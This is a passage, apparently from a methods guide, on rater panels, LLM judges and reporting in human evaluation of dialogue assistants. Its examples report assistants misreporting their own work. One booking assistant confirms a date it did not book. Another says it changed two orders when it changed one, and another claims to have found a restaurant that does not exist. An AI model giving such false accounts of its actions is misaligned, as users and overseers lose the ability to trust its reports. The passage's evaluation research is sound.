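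The number of ratings needed varies between studies. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest total number of ratings that could distinguish two simulated models on one measure of error ranged from 200 to 10,000 across seven datasets. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) found that a stable ranking of five to seven speech programs required about 100 to 200 raters. Their raters chose between pairs of recordings in ten Indian languages. This is harder than comparing two booking assistants in English, but three raters are still far fewer than 100.

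A fully nested design has two practical drawbacks for the booking team. Giving each of the 15 raters 10 separate goals would take 150 goals, so paid guests would have to hold 300 conversations instead of 100. And because no two raters would read the same dialogue, the team could not measure agreement between raters or notice if one had misunderstood a criterion.

Five groups of three raters avoid both problems. Each group scores 10 of the existing 50 goals, every dialogue still gets three scores, and the standard error falls from 0.154 to 0.115, as low as a panel of three could reach with unlimited goals. The main extra cost is training. At four hours each, 15 raters need 60 hours of training instead of the 12 needed for three, which adds €1,200 at €25 an hour. Six raters in two groups cost only €300 more than three and lower the standard error to 0.131. Six is also the smallest number of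 raters that could give a significant result in the sign test.

### When four raters were enough

A small panel can settle a comparison if the difference is large. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 with 17 practising hearing specialists. In each of 58 cases, the assistant and one of the specialists separately questioned the same simulated patient, in Chinese or English, and proposed a diagnosis and treatment. Four raters, some of whom had also supplied consultations, scored the transcripts without knowing which came from the assistant. Two raters scored each transcript, and no rater scored their own consultations.

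The assistant averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the specialists 2.96, a difference of 1.35 when calculated before rounding. The assistant scored higher in all 58 cases. On a scale from 1 to 3, the difference would be about 0.67 points, well above the 0.4 points that simulations by Card and colleagues suggest a small panel can detect.

Li and colleagues' main test averaged the two raters' scores for each transcript and treated the 58 cases as the sample. It gave a 95% interval of 1.15 to 1.54 and a p-value with 19 zeros after the decimal point. That interval allows for other cases but not for other raters, so the researchers also reported each rater's own difference and repeated the main test without each rater in turn:

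| Rater | That rater's own difference | Difference without that rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.19 | +1.36 |
| 2 | +0.64 | +1.60 |
| 3 | +2.34 | +1.10 |
| 4 | +1.38 | +1.32 |

All four raters favoured the assistant, and no single rater was responsible for the result. Treating their four differences as the sample instead gives an average of 1.39, with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 2.51 and p = 0.03. The evidence still favours the assistant, but the size of its advantage is far less certain than the main interval suggests. A sign test would give p = 0.125, because it uses only the direction of each difference and ignores that all four are large.

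The raters' differences had a standard deviation of 0.71 on the five-point scale, or 0.35 on a scale from 1 to 3. The invented booking raters vary much less, at 0.20. Part of the spread may come from the cases, because rater 3 scored only Chinese consultations. The assistant's advantage seemed twice as large in Chinese as in English, but about half of that gap disappeared without rater 3. Li and colleagues could not tell whether rater 3 was unusually harsh on the specialists or, as a native speaker, better at noticing their faults. Four raters were enough for the main comparison, but not for comparing the two languages.

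More raters would not have solved every problem with the comparison. The developers had used the same 21-item scoring form to improve the assistant, while the specialists had never seen the form. Additional raters using that form would still have favoured the assistant for being tuned to it.

### Analysing the scores

The best first step is to plot each rater's average difference between A and B as a dot with an interval around it, using a separate plot for each criterion. With 50 goals and the invented variances, each interval is about ±0.26. The plot for consistency would show two raters favouring A and one near zero. The booking team should then read the dialogues on which rater 3 disagreed with the others, in case rater 3 has applied a ruling differently.

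The main analysis can be an ordinal mixed-effects model, a regression for ordered scores that treats the raters and goals as samples from larger populations. Adapted from Steen and Markert to the booking study, it is:

log(chance of a score of c or lower / chance of a higher score) = threshold for c − (effect of the assistant + effects of the rater + effects of the goal)

The model estimates two thresholds, one between 1 and 2 and one between 2 and 3, so the levels need not be evenly spaced. If the effect of choosing A over B is 0.5, the odds of a higher score are e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as great with A. If B gets a 3 in 40% of dialogues, A would get a 3 in about 52%.

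A mixed-effects model needs two effects for each rater, one for severity and one for preference between assistants A and B. It also needs two for each goal, one for difficulty and one for how well the goal suits each assistant. A model that omits the raters' preferences is still a mixed-effects model, but it brings back the false positives.

Simulations by Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, suggest that ordinal mixed-effects models are better at detecting small differences than models that treat the scores as evenly spaced. Ordinal models are still uncommon. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found eight uses of such models, compared with 84 t-tests. Another 61 analyses used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test also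 assumes that a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 3, because it subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, though many researchers consider it safe for ordered scores.

A's odds of getting a 3 for consistency are 2.7 times B's, but its odds of avoiding a 1 are a third of B's. The standard ordinal model assumes that a better assistant is better at both thresholds, so it would combine these opposite results into one misleading effect. The team should let the effect differ between the thresholds, or analyse the shares of 1s and 3s separately.

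The model also cannot make up for a shortage of raters. With three people, it may estimate the variance in raters' leanings as zero and so treat the raters as interchangeable. Common software for these models also uses the 1.96 cut-off, no matter how few raters there are. Instead of estimating the variance, the team can try a range of plausible values. The standard error for the booking study is 0.112 with Card and colleagues' low figure and 0.163 with their high one, and A's lead is less than two standard errors in both cases.

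Steen and Markert offer a simpler alternative, averaging each system's scores within each group of raters and using the group averages as the data. Five groups of three would give five independent differences between the systems for an ordinary test. A single panel of three who all score the same dialogues gives only one difference, so the test cannot be run.

Next, the team repeats the comparison, leaving out one rater at a time. A's lead in consistency is 0.09 without rater 1, 0.11 without rater 2 and 0.22 without rater 3. A stays ahead each time, but this is only weakly reassuring, because the check tests whether the result depends on one rater, not whether a fourth person would agree. The three positive leads also obscure the fact that rater 3 saw no advantage for A.

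The team also tests three criteria, which gives it three chances of a false positive. If the criteria were independent and each test had a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and no corrected value may be lower than the one before it. Suppose the p-values are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.60. They become 0.06, 0.08 and 0.60, so the first two results are no longer significant at the 5% level.

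The team can avoid the correction by choosing one main criterion before anyone sees the scores and treating the others as secondary. Li and colleagues did this with their overall score, then corrected the tests of the 21 separate items. After the correction, the assistant kept its advantage on every item except inventing facts. The difference there was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers warn against reading that as proof of equality. Likewise, failing to find a difference in fluency between A and B in the booking study does not show that they are equally fluent.

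### A claim about these three people

A team that can't recruit more raters can make a narrower claim, about only what its three raters think. This treats the raters as fixed, which removes the rater term from the formula. The variance is then 0.0072 + 0.0033 = 0.0105, which gives a standard error of 0.102. To test the difference, the team averages the three raters' differences for each goal and runs a paired t-test on the 50 averages, much as Li and colleagues did with their 58 cases.

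Even this doesn't establish A's lead in consistency, because the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.35, which includes zero. The team can only report that the three raters scored A higher on these 50 goals. With 500 goals and the same lead, the interval would be about 0.08 to 0.20, and the team could say that these raters would probably favour A on other goals of the same kind, but not that guests or other trained raters would favour it.

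The narrower claim, about these raters only, is sometimes all a company needs, such as when three quality inspectors decide which assistant goes live and only their standard matters. The result is easier to extend to other people when the raters report facts that anyone can check, such as whether a system falsely promised free parking. B's lead in engagingness is harder to extend because it rests on three people's guesses, and another three might guess differently.

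## What the ratings do and do not show about task success and user experience

A guest asks a booking assistant for a double room in Whitby on Saturday 20 June. The assistant offers the Harbour View at £98 with free parking, and she accepts. "Booked for Saturday 20 June," it replies. "Your reference is 4TM8. Enjoy the sea air!" But the command it sent to the hotel's database reserved Sunday 21 June.

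A rater who reads only the conversation would give this dialogue a 3 on all three criteria. Only the consistency score could reflect the mistake, because consistency covers conflicts with the database, but the rater would need to see the reservation itself. The hotel's list of rooms and prices would not reveal the mistake. Even a rater who saw the reservation would still give a 3 for fluency and engagingness, since the guest understood every reply and willingly continued until she had her booking reference.

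A guest can end up with the wrong night in other ways, which need different evidence:

| What happened | Where a rater can see it | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant confirms Saturday but reserves Sunday | The reservation | 1 |
| The guest asks for Saturday, and the assistant offers and reserves Sunday without comment | The transcript | 1 |
| The guest's card gives Saturday, but the person playing her asks for Sunday | The card | 3 |

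All three dialogues fail a success check based on the card. In the last one, the assistant did what the guest asked, so the team should read the failed dialogues before attributing the failures to the assistant.

### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

In September 2026, Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon reported how often raters like failed dialogues. Their study, GAUGE, used retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A language model played the customer in one of six styles, such as cooperative, anxious or rude. A program checked the result in the database, and a language model did part of the checking for the retail tasks.

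Three people from outside the project rated the same 150 dialogues from 1 to 7 on satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. They did not know which dialogues had failed. Their alpha for satisfaction was 0.79, which is high for a dialogue panel. Forty dialogues scored at least 5 for satisfaction, and 23 of them (57.5%) had failed the customer's task.

That percentage needs to be compared with the base rate, the share of all 150 dialogues that failed. A failure rate of 57.5% among satisfying dialogues would make satisfaction a fairly good sign of task success if 90% of all dialogues had failed, but a bad sign if only 20% had. The actual base rate was 57.3% (86 of 150), in a stratified sample made up of set groups of dialogues instead of a random selection.

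| Panel's verdict | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfying | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction with a dialogue therefore did not help predict whether the customer got what they wanted. With only 40 satisfying dialogues, the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 72%, so this comparison alone could miss a moderate link. The rank correlation between satisfaction and success over all 150 dialogues is better evidence because it uses the full range of scores. It was −0.15, with an interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, which almost rules out a positive relation in this sample.

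Combining the shop and the airline could still hide a relation within each. When a language model played the part of a shopper and rated a larger set of dialogues, 24.1% of the shop dialogues it found satisfying had failed, compared with 62.1% of the airline ones. The invented split below shows what such a difference can do. It fits the panel's published totals, including 85 shop dialogues and 65 airline ones:

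| Domain | Failures among satisfying dialogues | Failures among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 3 of 10 (30%) | 37 of 75 (49%) |
| Airline | 20 of 30 (67%) | 26 of 35 (74%) |
| Both | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 63 of 110 (57.3%) |

Here, satisfying dialogues fail less often than unsatisfying ones in both domains, but most of the satisfying ones come from the airline domain, where failures are more common, so the two groups have the same overall failure rate. For the same reason, a booking team should compare satisfaction with success separately for simple and difficult goals.

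The raters' instructions also explain part of the result. Bodhwani and colleagues told them to rate the feeling of being served, "not the mechanics", and showed them only the words the customer could see. In one dialogue, a customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple v-neck. The assistant reported that it had made both changes, but had left one order unchanged. The panel gave this dialogue 5.5 and could not have detected the missing change from the visible text.

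Raters gave high satisfaction scores even to an assistant that completed no tasks. The researchers made 12 versions of one assistant, some with deliberate handicaps, and limited this one to six steps per dialogue. Its average satisfaction was 4.64, higher than that of ten of the other 11 versions. Each of its replies seemed helpful until the conversation stopped.

None of the five criteria in GAUGE was consistency, fluency or engagingness as the booking study defines them. Clarity, which is close to fluency, had a correlation of 0.09 with success. The question about returning, which is close to asking whether someone would use the assistant again, had a correlation of −0.17. These results are a good reason not to treat fluency or engagingness as a sign of success, or consistency when raters see only the transcript. But no criterion in GAUGE involved checking the assistant's statements against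 a record, so the study does not show that raters with the reservation in front of them would miss a wrong night.

### Quality scores that rank assistants differently

Even if ratings say little about single dialogues, they might still identify the better assistant. *ToolTurns*, from November 2026, tested this with nine language models on 2,620 problems, each consisting of an opening request and two follow-ups. A language-model judge decided whether the assistant had met each request. The same judge scored the dialogues for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Three of the nine models show how far the two rankings could differ:

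| Model | Quality score | Rank for quality | Requests met | Rank for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 1 | 56.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 2 | 69.6% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 7 | 67.9% | 2 |

The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23 across all nine models. GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 cause most of the disagreement, and without them the correlation is 0.89. Excluding them after seeing the results is not a fair test, but it does show that a different choice of models could have produced a much higher correlation.

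GPT-5.4-mini scored well on quality partly because it did little. It made the fewest calls to outside tools, 3.6 per dialogue, and sometimes stopped before completing a request, but it still got the highest scores for efficiency and consistency. Efficiency alone gave it an advantage of 0.018 over Claude Opus 4.8, which is larger than its overall lead of 0.008.

The consistency result matters most for the booking study because *ToolTurns* defines consistency similarly, as whether the assistant's claims agree with what its tools returned. The models' consistency scores had a rank correlation of about −0.12 with their task success. An assistant that searches once, finds nothing and tells the guest so is consistent, even though a second search might have found her a room. Checking claims against the record can therefore detect a false confirmation but not an assistant that stopped trying too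 soon.

The judge, rather than a panel of people, ranked these nine models. When people checked samples of its work, agreement (kappa) was 0.68 for success and 0.53 for quality, so the quality ranking is less reliable.

In *ATOD*, Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) also found almost no correlation between completing goals and the coherence of the whole dialogue (−0.11 for medium dialogues and 0.13 for complex ones). This evidence is weaker, partly because language models wrote and scored all 1,000 dialogues. Coherence also averaged about 4.4 out of 5, and at least 93% of the goals with a final result succeeded. With scores this close to the maximum, the correlation was likely to be low even if goal completion and coherence were related.

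### Reading someone else's conversation

A program can check whether a booking succeeded, but only the user knows how the conversation felt. Outside raters have to guess, so the validity of their scores depends on how accurately they guess. Finch and Choi's expert matched users' ratings little better than chance, and the readers in the study by Numaya and colleagues did not do much better.

One user in the latter study, who was excited about moving out west, rated how much they liked the conversation 1 out of 5, while the three readers' ratings averaged 3.67. How much users liked a conversation correlated strongly with how much they felt the system talked as they did (0.75 in emotional chats and 0.67 in factual ones). The readers' ratings of this similarity had no clear relation to the users'. A guest booking a room probably cares less about style, so users and readers may differ less on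 booking dialogues.

Users are not a good standard for judging task success, however. The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues held the conversations themselves, yet they reported success about as often when the dialogue had failed the database check as when it had passed. The guest in Whitby would also have reported success, because she could not see the reservation.

Before checking whether outside raters agree with the user, a team can check whether they agree with one another. How well they do depends on the criterion. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. After seven careless workers were removed, 117 remained, and each conversation had about five ratings on 18 criteria. The table gives the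 reliability of their scores. The middle column shows the reliability for a panel of three, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Criterion | One rater | Three raters | About five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of recommendations | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Intention to use | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

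The result for humanness may be unfair to the raters, because everyone in these conversations was human and there was little real difference to detect. Rapport surely did vary, but a panel of three would still measure it poorly.

Joko found a similar pattern with nine real recommendation systems. Alpha was 0.48 for whether the system had completed its task, 0.29 for efficiency and 0.23 for whether it had interested the user. Engagingness in the booking study is more like the last two, so it will probably be the least reliable of the three criteria.

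### Testing for a halo effect

The crowdworkers' scores on most of the 18 criteria were correlated, most closely for satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to buy. Müller and colleagues conclude that a strong halo effect had reduced many criteria to one general judgment. In GAUGE, correlations among the five criteria ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so the panel's five scores largely reflected a single judgment.

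High correlations between criteria do not prove a halo effect, because a person who recommends the right films may also deserve more trust. Low correlations can come from noisy ratings, so they do not rule out a halo effect. In the film study, humanness and rapport correlated less with the overall verdict, but they were also among the noisiest criteria. Humanness and satisfaction had reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.69, so independent noise alone would limit their correlation to about 0.53, even if raters saw no difference between the two.

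The booking data allow a better test, because all three raters score every dialogue on every criterion. The team compares two correlations:

- between a rater's consistency scores and the same rater's engagingness scores
- between a rater's consistency scores and another rater's engagingness scores

Suppose the average correlation between consistency and engagingness scores is 0.50 when both scores come from the same rater and 0.15 when they come from different raters. If consistent dialogues were more engaging, the correlation would also appear between raters. Something particular to each rater must account for the difference of 0.35, most likely a halo effect.

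This test misses a halo effect that all the raters share, such as when a charming tone makes them all more forgiving. To check for one, the team can write a warmer version of each of 12 dialogues without changing any facts, and have each rater score both versions in separate sessions. The consistency scores should stay the same. If they rise by an average of 0.3 over the 36 pairs of scores, the raters are scoring consistency higher because of the warmer tone.

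*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) uses a simpler sign, which is how much a rater's scores vary across criteria. Scores varied less when workers rated several criteria at once. For the booking panel, low variation is hard to interpret on its own, because a good dialogue deserves a 3 on all three criteria.

Scoring one criterion at a time may weaken the halo effect. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an example value before rating dialogues gave scores closer to that value. This bias was slightly weaker when they rated two qualities on separate screens than when they rated them together, but it is a different bias from the halo effect. Reading all 100 dialogues once per criterion would take the booking panel 75 hours instead of 25. A trial on 20 dialogues would take 15 hours and show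 whether each rater's scores on the three criteria become less correlated. The panel already scores consistency on a separate screen, after the record appears.

### When a small panel approves a judge

Many teams recruit a small panel to find out whether a language model can take over the rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this decision that needs only a modest number of human ratings. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to studies in which different people rate different items. The procedure draws items at random, takes several human ratings of each, and replaces one of them with the model's. It repeats this many times and compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human panels. If agreement is not noticeably lower in the mixed panels, the model can stand in for a person. About 100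 items are often enough, so the booking study is about the right size.

A judge model that passes a test of agreement with human raters scores as they do, including where they are wrong. In GAUGE, satisfaction scores from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 correlated with the panel's at 0.846 and 0.827, about as well as people's scores correlated with one another's (0.85). By that standard, either model could replace a rater. But when the two models played a shopper who saw only the conversation, 59.5% of the dialogues that each rated as satisfying had failed, slightly more than the failure rate across all dialogues.

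The same models did better when Bodhwani and colleagues had them act as a supervisor who could see the customer's goal and the assistant's tool calls, and who put company policy and solving the problem first. In a larger set of about 3,700 dialogues, 40.2% had failed, compared with 20.0% of those that Claude accepted. The advantage was smaller on the panel's own 150 dialogues, where 30 of the 63 it accepted had failed. Claude also gave full marks to the dialogue with the unchanged T-shirt order. Seeing the tool calls helps, but it doesn't replace checking the database. A team that chose its judge only by agreement with the panel might well have picked the shopper over the supervisor.

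A judge that ranks very different assistants correctly can still misrank similar ones. The supervisor's ranking of 25 assistants had a correlation of 0.94 with their success, but among pairs whose success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it ranked the worse assistant higher 31% of the time. Averaging four judges gave the same 31%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. King and Flanigan's judge of software assistants ranked most pairs correctly, but it was tested only on pairs that people could tell apart. The booking assistants A and B made 41 and 44 correct bookings out of 50, a gap of six percentage points, and a judge is least reliable when the gap is that small.

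Matching human judgments is also a questionable goal when people disagree with each other. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues took 175 pairs of hotel and restaurant dialogues from their study of personality and asked two people per pair which dialogue the user would find more satisfying. Two language models judged the same pairs.

| Choices compared | Two people | A person and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ties allowed | 47.4% | 59.0% |
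| Ties left out | 65.1% | 76.3% |

The judges rarely called a tie, while people did so in 22% of their ratings, which lowers the figures in the top row.

People can agree with a judge more than with one another because their choices are noisier than the judge's. Suppose each person makes the more popular choice 77.5% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.775² + 0.225² = 65% of pairs. A judge that always made the popular choice would agree with each of them 77.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 76.3% in the study. These judges therefore predicted a reader's choices almost as well as possible.

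The ratings may not predict well what a user would choose, because no real user rated these dialogues. The people and judges were also told to ignore task success.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a computer, suggests that outside raters may miss some of what determines success. Two people rated 990 results for satisfaction. Their ratings agreed more with those of a language-model judge, also an outsider, than with those of the simulated user (weighted kappa with the judge was 0.52 and 0.60 for the two people). But the simulated user had full information about what it was meant to want, and its ratings separated successes from failures better. Choosing the judge that agreed best with people would again have meant choosing the one whose ratings were less informative about success.

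In the Salesforce study of a voice agent, the raters agreed so little that a judge could match them almost by chance. GAUGE's raters agreed closely, but matching them was still not enough. A booking team should therefore compare a judge with the panel on fluency, with the guests on engagingness, and with the database on anything the team can look up.

### The case for rating manner

Success checks also miss errors, some of which a panel is good at catching. *TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre of Cambridge. The database has none, but the assistant says it has found one and offers to book a table. The user then asks for European food instead, and the assistant finds three restaurants. Two standard measures of success give the dialogue 100% because the false claim did not affect the final result. A rater who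 can see the search results would catch it.

Success checks also miss rudeness, because an assistant can complete a booking in a hostile tone that a hotel would not want used with its guests. When Shoaeinaeini and colleagues told their system that a user was disagreeable, two of the three language models copied the user's hostile tone. Across all three models, the judges preferred the plain version by 68% to 32%.

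Some users need more than a completed task. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses simulated users with different temperaments. Those who doubted themselves had the highest average score for task success, 78.71, and the lowest for having their needs met, 37.13. They wanted the assistant to check a doubtful fact against their account or order. A guest who is unsure whether she gave the right date may want the same, and the team cannot tell from a correct reservation whether the assistant reassured her.

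Ratings are most useful where both assistants get the same result. If both correctly refuse one of the ten impossible booking goals, the success check scores them the same. But one may say "No rooms found" and stop, while the other explains that rooms start at £85 and offers to search nearby towns, and that difference affects what the guest does next.

Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is worth measuring, and object only to using it in place of task success. That seems right, but people also rate a dialogue when it ends, before they see the consequences. The guest in Whitby would have been pleased with the assistant on the day she booked, and unhappy with it when she reached the reception desk on Saturday. A pleasant manner adds to a correct booking, but it can make a wrong one worse because it gives her less reason to check.

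### What to measure beside the ratings

| Measure | How to get it | What the panel's scores can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | Compare the reservation with the guest's card, and count correct refusals separately | The wrong night, or no booking at all |
| False statements | Compare each claim with the record, including claims the assistant later corrects | How often the assistant is wrong, since one score covers the whole dialogue |
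| Effort | Count exchanges and repeated questions | A booking that took twice as long as it should |
| The guest's own view | Ask the person who played the guest | Annoyance or doubt that the guest did not express |
| Later trouble, for a system in use | Count cancellations and calls to the hotel | Mistakes that come to light after the conversation |

Effort needs to be compared with the work a task requires, because the shortest dialogue is not always the best. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a test of voice assistants, makes this comparison and recommends reporting it beside every completion score. Of its process measures, doing too little was the best sign of failure. In tasks where the assistant guided someone on foot, the most successful system exceeded the expected effort in 80% of conversations. For the booking study, the team can estimate how many exchanges each goal needs and count the dialogues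 well above or below that number.

The questionnaire by Zhou and colleagues is a good model for getting the guest's own view. It offers five answers on success, from a failed task to one that exceeded expectations, and covers efficiency, the number of questions, the effort of answering them, the flow of the conversation and whether the person would use the assistant again. At two minutes per dialogue, all 100 would take a little over three hours. The team could then show each guest the actual reservation and ask again whether they would use the assistant. A large drop in willingness would mean that the first answers depended on guests not noticing mistakes.

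The team should also compare the panel's scores with the outcomes, as in GAUGE. Of the 100 booking dialogues, 15 failed, nine with A and six with B. Suppose 60 dialogues averaged above 2.5 for consistency. If three of those 60 failed (5%) and 12 of the other 40 did (30%), a low consistency score helps predict failure. If instead nine of the 60 and six of the 40 failed, the failure rate is 15% in both groups and the scores don't help predict failure. If that happens even though the raters had every reservation on their screens, the team should check which conflicts they missed, starting with the nine failed dialogues that scored well.

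## Reporting a study and checking someone else's

Readers won't know that the booking team's 900 scores came from three people who each read all 100 dialogues unless the team reports it. Two large surveys from 2026 show that papers on language technology often leave out the details readers need to judge such scores.

### What papers leave out

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 in which people judged longer machine-written texts, such as summaries or dialogues. Five people then read 284 of the papers, all from 2024 or 2025, and looked for 20 details in each. They counted any mention of a detail, however brief. More than half of the papers included seven or fewer of the details, and none included all 20.

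Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered studies from as far back as 2018 and also included those in which people label data to build a dataset. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details from each paper. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, it matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79.2%). Some percentages in the last column below come from adding up counts in their appendix.

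| Detail | 284 papers, 2024–25 | 2,667 tasks, 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% | 86% |
| Number of raters | 77% | 63% |
| Raters per item | – | 65% |
| Items per rater | – | 23% |
| Instructions | 52% | 34% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% | 40% |
| Training | – | 19% |

The surveys' figures for instructions differ partly because Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted instructions only if someone could repeat the study from them. By that standard, the share of tasks with instructions rose from 20% in 2018–2021 to 40% in 2022–2025. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and raters, but reporting was already improving, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

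A missing detail doesn't mean that the researchers skipped the step. They may have trained their raters well and never mentioned it.

### What each gap hides

Readers need to know how many people rated the dialogues and who scored what. "Three ratings per dialogue" leaves out both. Even if every rater in the booking study had to score both assistants on the same goal, there could be anywhere from three to 150 raters. With the variances invented for that study, the standard error of the difference between A and B is 0.154 with three raters and 0.104 with 150. The number of raters is not enough by itself, because one of 15 raters may have done half the work.

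A sample size needs a unit, because "100 samples" could mean 100 dialogues or 100 replies from ten dialogues, which would reveal much less about how the assistant handles different guests. If the size is missing, readers can't tell how fragile a lead is. A's lead of 0.14 for consistency is 21 points over 150 scores. With only five goals, a lead of two points over 15 scores would be almost the same size, and both points could come from one rater.

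Without the raters' instructions, a reader can't tell which meaning of consistency the raters applied or whether they could see the hotel's record. The same assistant could average 3.0 under one set of instructions and 1.0 under another.

If a paper omits agreement, readers can't estimate how reliable the panel's averages are. A single agreement figure for all criteria can mislead them. For example, alphas of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.06 average 0.52, which seems tolerable even though the scores for the third criterion are almost pure noise. Only 17% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read reported how many items the agreement figure was based on.

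Exclusions are the easiest detail to overlook, and only 6% of those papers mentioned removing any ratings. In the booking study, dropping rater 3 would raise A's lead from 0.14 to 0.22. Readers need to see both figures, even if there is a good reason to drop the rater.

### A datasheet for the booking study

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a standard form for recording all this. Each form covers one experiment, in which people compare one set of systems under one design. It has five parts: the paper and its resources, the systems, the sample and raters, the criteria, and ethics. Many questions are multiple choice, so that readers can compare studies. For example, the researchers tick whether they knew the raters beforehand and whether any researchers were also raters. They can also fill in the form before the study, as a public record of their plans.

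One question is what statistical power the sample has. Mei and colleagues found no paper that used a power calculation to choose its sample size, so most teams would have to leave the answer blank or do the calculation for the first time.

The full form covers many kinds of language systems, and much of it doesn't apply to a small panel rating dialogues. A shorter list would do for the booking study:

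| Item | What the booking team would report |
|---|---|
| Raters and their ties to the authors | Three paid outsiders who had not worked on either assistant, and how the team found them |
| Training | Four hours each, with 24 dialogues kept out of the main study, and the ruling on silent corrections that came out of it |
| Questions and levels | The exact wording of every question, level description and ruling, and what raters could see when they answered |
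| Assignment | Every rater scored all 100 dialogues in a different random order, plus ten hidden repeats |
| Raw scores by rater | A file with 990 rows, one per score, giving the rater's number, dialogue, assistant, goal, criterion and session |
| Agreement by criterion | How often each score occurred, ordinal alpha with its interval, and each rater's average |
| Analysis | The main criterion, chosen in advance, each rater's difference between A and B, and the method behind each interval |
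| Exclusions | Any rater or dialogue left out, the reason, and the result with and without it |

If space is short, the file of raw scores is the most valuable item to include, because readers can use it to work out the agreement and differences between raters. The file should identify raters by number instead of name. Colleagues may still recognise someone on a panel of three, so the team should get the raters' consent before publishing the file.

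Raw data also help when a paper contradicts itself. Mei and colleagues include an example paragraph that reports their own study as they recommend. It gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for yes-or-no questions, while their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The difference hardly affects their findings, but a reader would need the original answers to find out which figures are right.

### When other people repeat the study

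The strongest check on a rating study is to run it again with new raters. In the ReproHum project, universities repeat published human evaluations, usually one criterion on one dataset at a time. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports on 19 repeat studies, most of them from this project. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) adds eight more.

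The original authors had agreed to take part and gave the labs very detailed information that an ordinary reader would not have. Such help is common in repeat studies. *With a Little Help from the Authors*, a 2023 repeat of a study of translation errors, thanks two of the original researchers for their help.

ReproHum tried to settle every unclear detail of the original experiments but gave this up as infeasible. Where a detail remained unclear, the labs proposed a solution, and both labs repeating that experiment used the agreed version. One original paper showed its scores only in a bar chart, so the team repeating the study estimated them by counting pixels. For another paper, two teams recalculated the averages from the original raters' raw responses, but their results didn't match the published figures or each other.

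The table shows eight experiments that originally had two to seven raters. The last column counts the pairs of systems that new raters put in the same order as the original raters did. Some of the "systems" are texts written by people, and four experiments have results from two repeats.

| What people judged | Original raters | Systems | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | 7 | 12 of 21, 18 of 21 |
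| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3, 1 of 3 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 | 3 | 3 of 3, 3 of 3 |
| Errors in scientific definitions, if both raters saw one | 2 | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 7 | 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 6 | 6 of 15 |
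| Overall quality of summaries of long documents | 2 | 2 | 1 of 1, 0 of 1 |

That makes 12 repeats, six of which kept every pair in the original order. Across all 12, 57 of 83 pairs (69%) matched the original order, compared with about half expected by chance. Half of those pairs come from the meeting summaries, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Repeats of papers whose authors can't or won't help would probably match less often.

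The fact-checking experiment shows how much can depend on which three people do the rating. Raters ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one reference explanation and two written by programs. In the original study, the reference explanations came first, with an average rank of 1.48, where 1 is best. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated the study and confirmed the original order, with the reference explanations averaging 1.62. In the other repeat, they came last, averaging 2.18.

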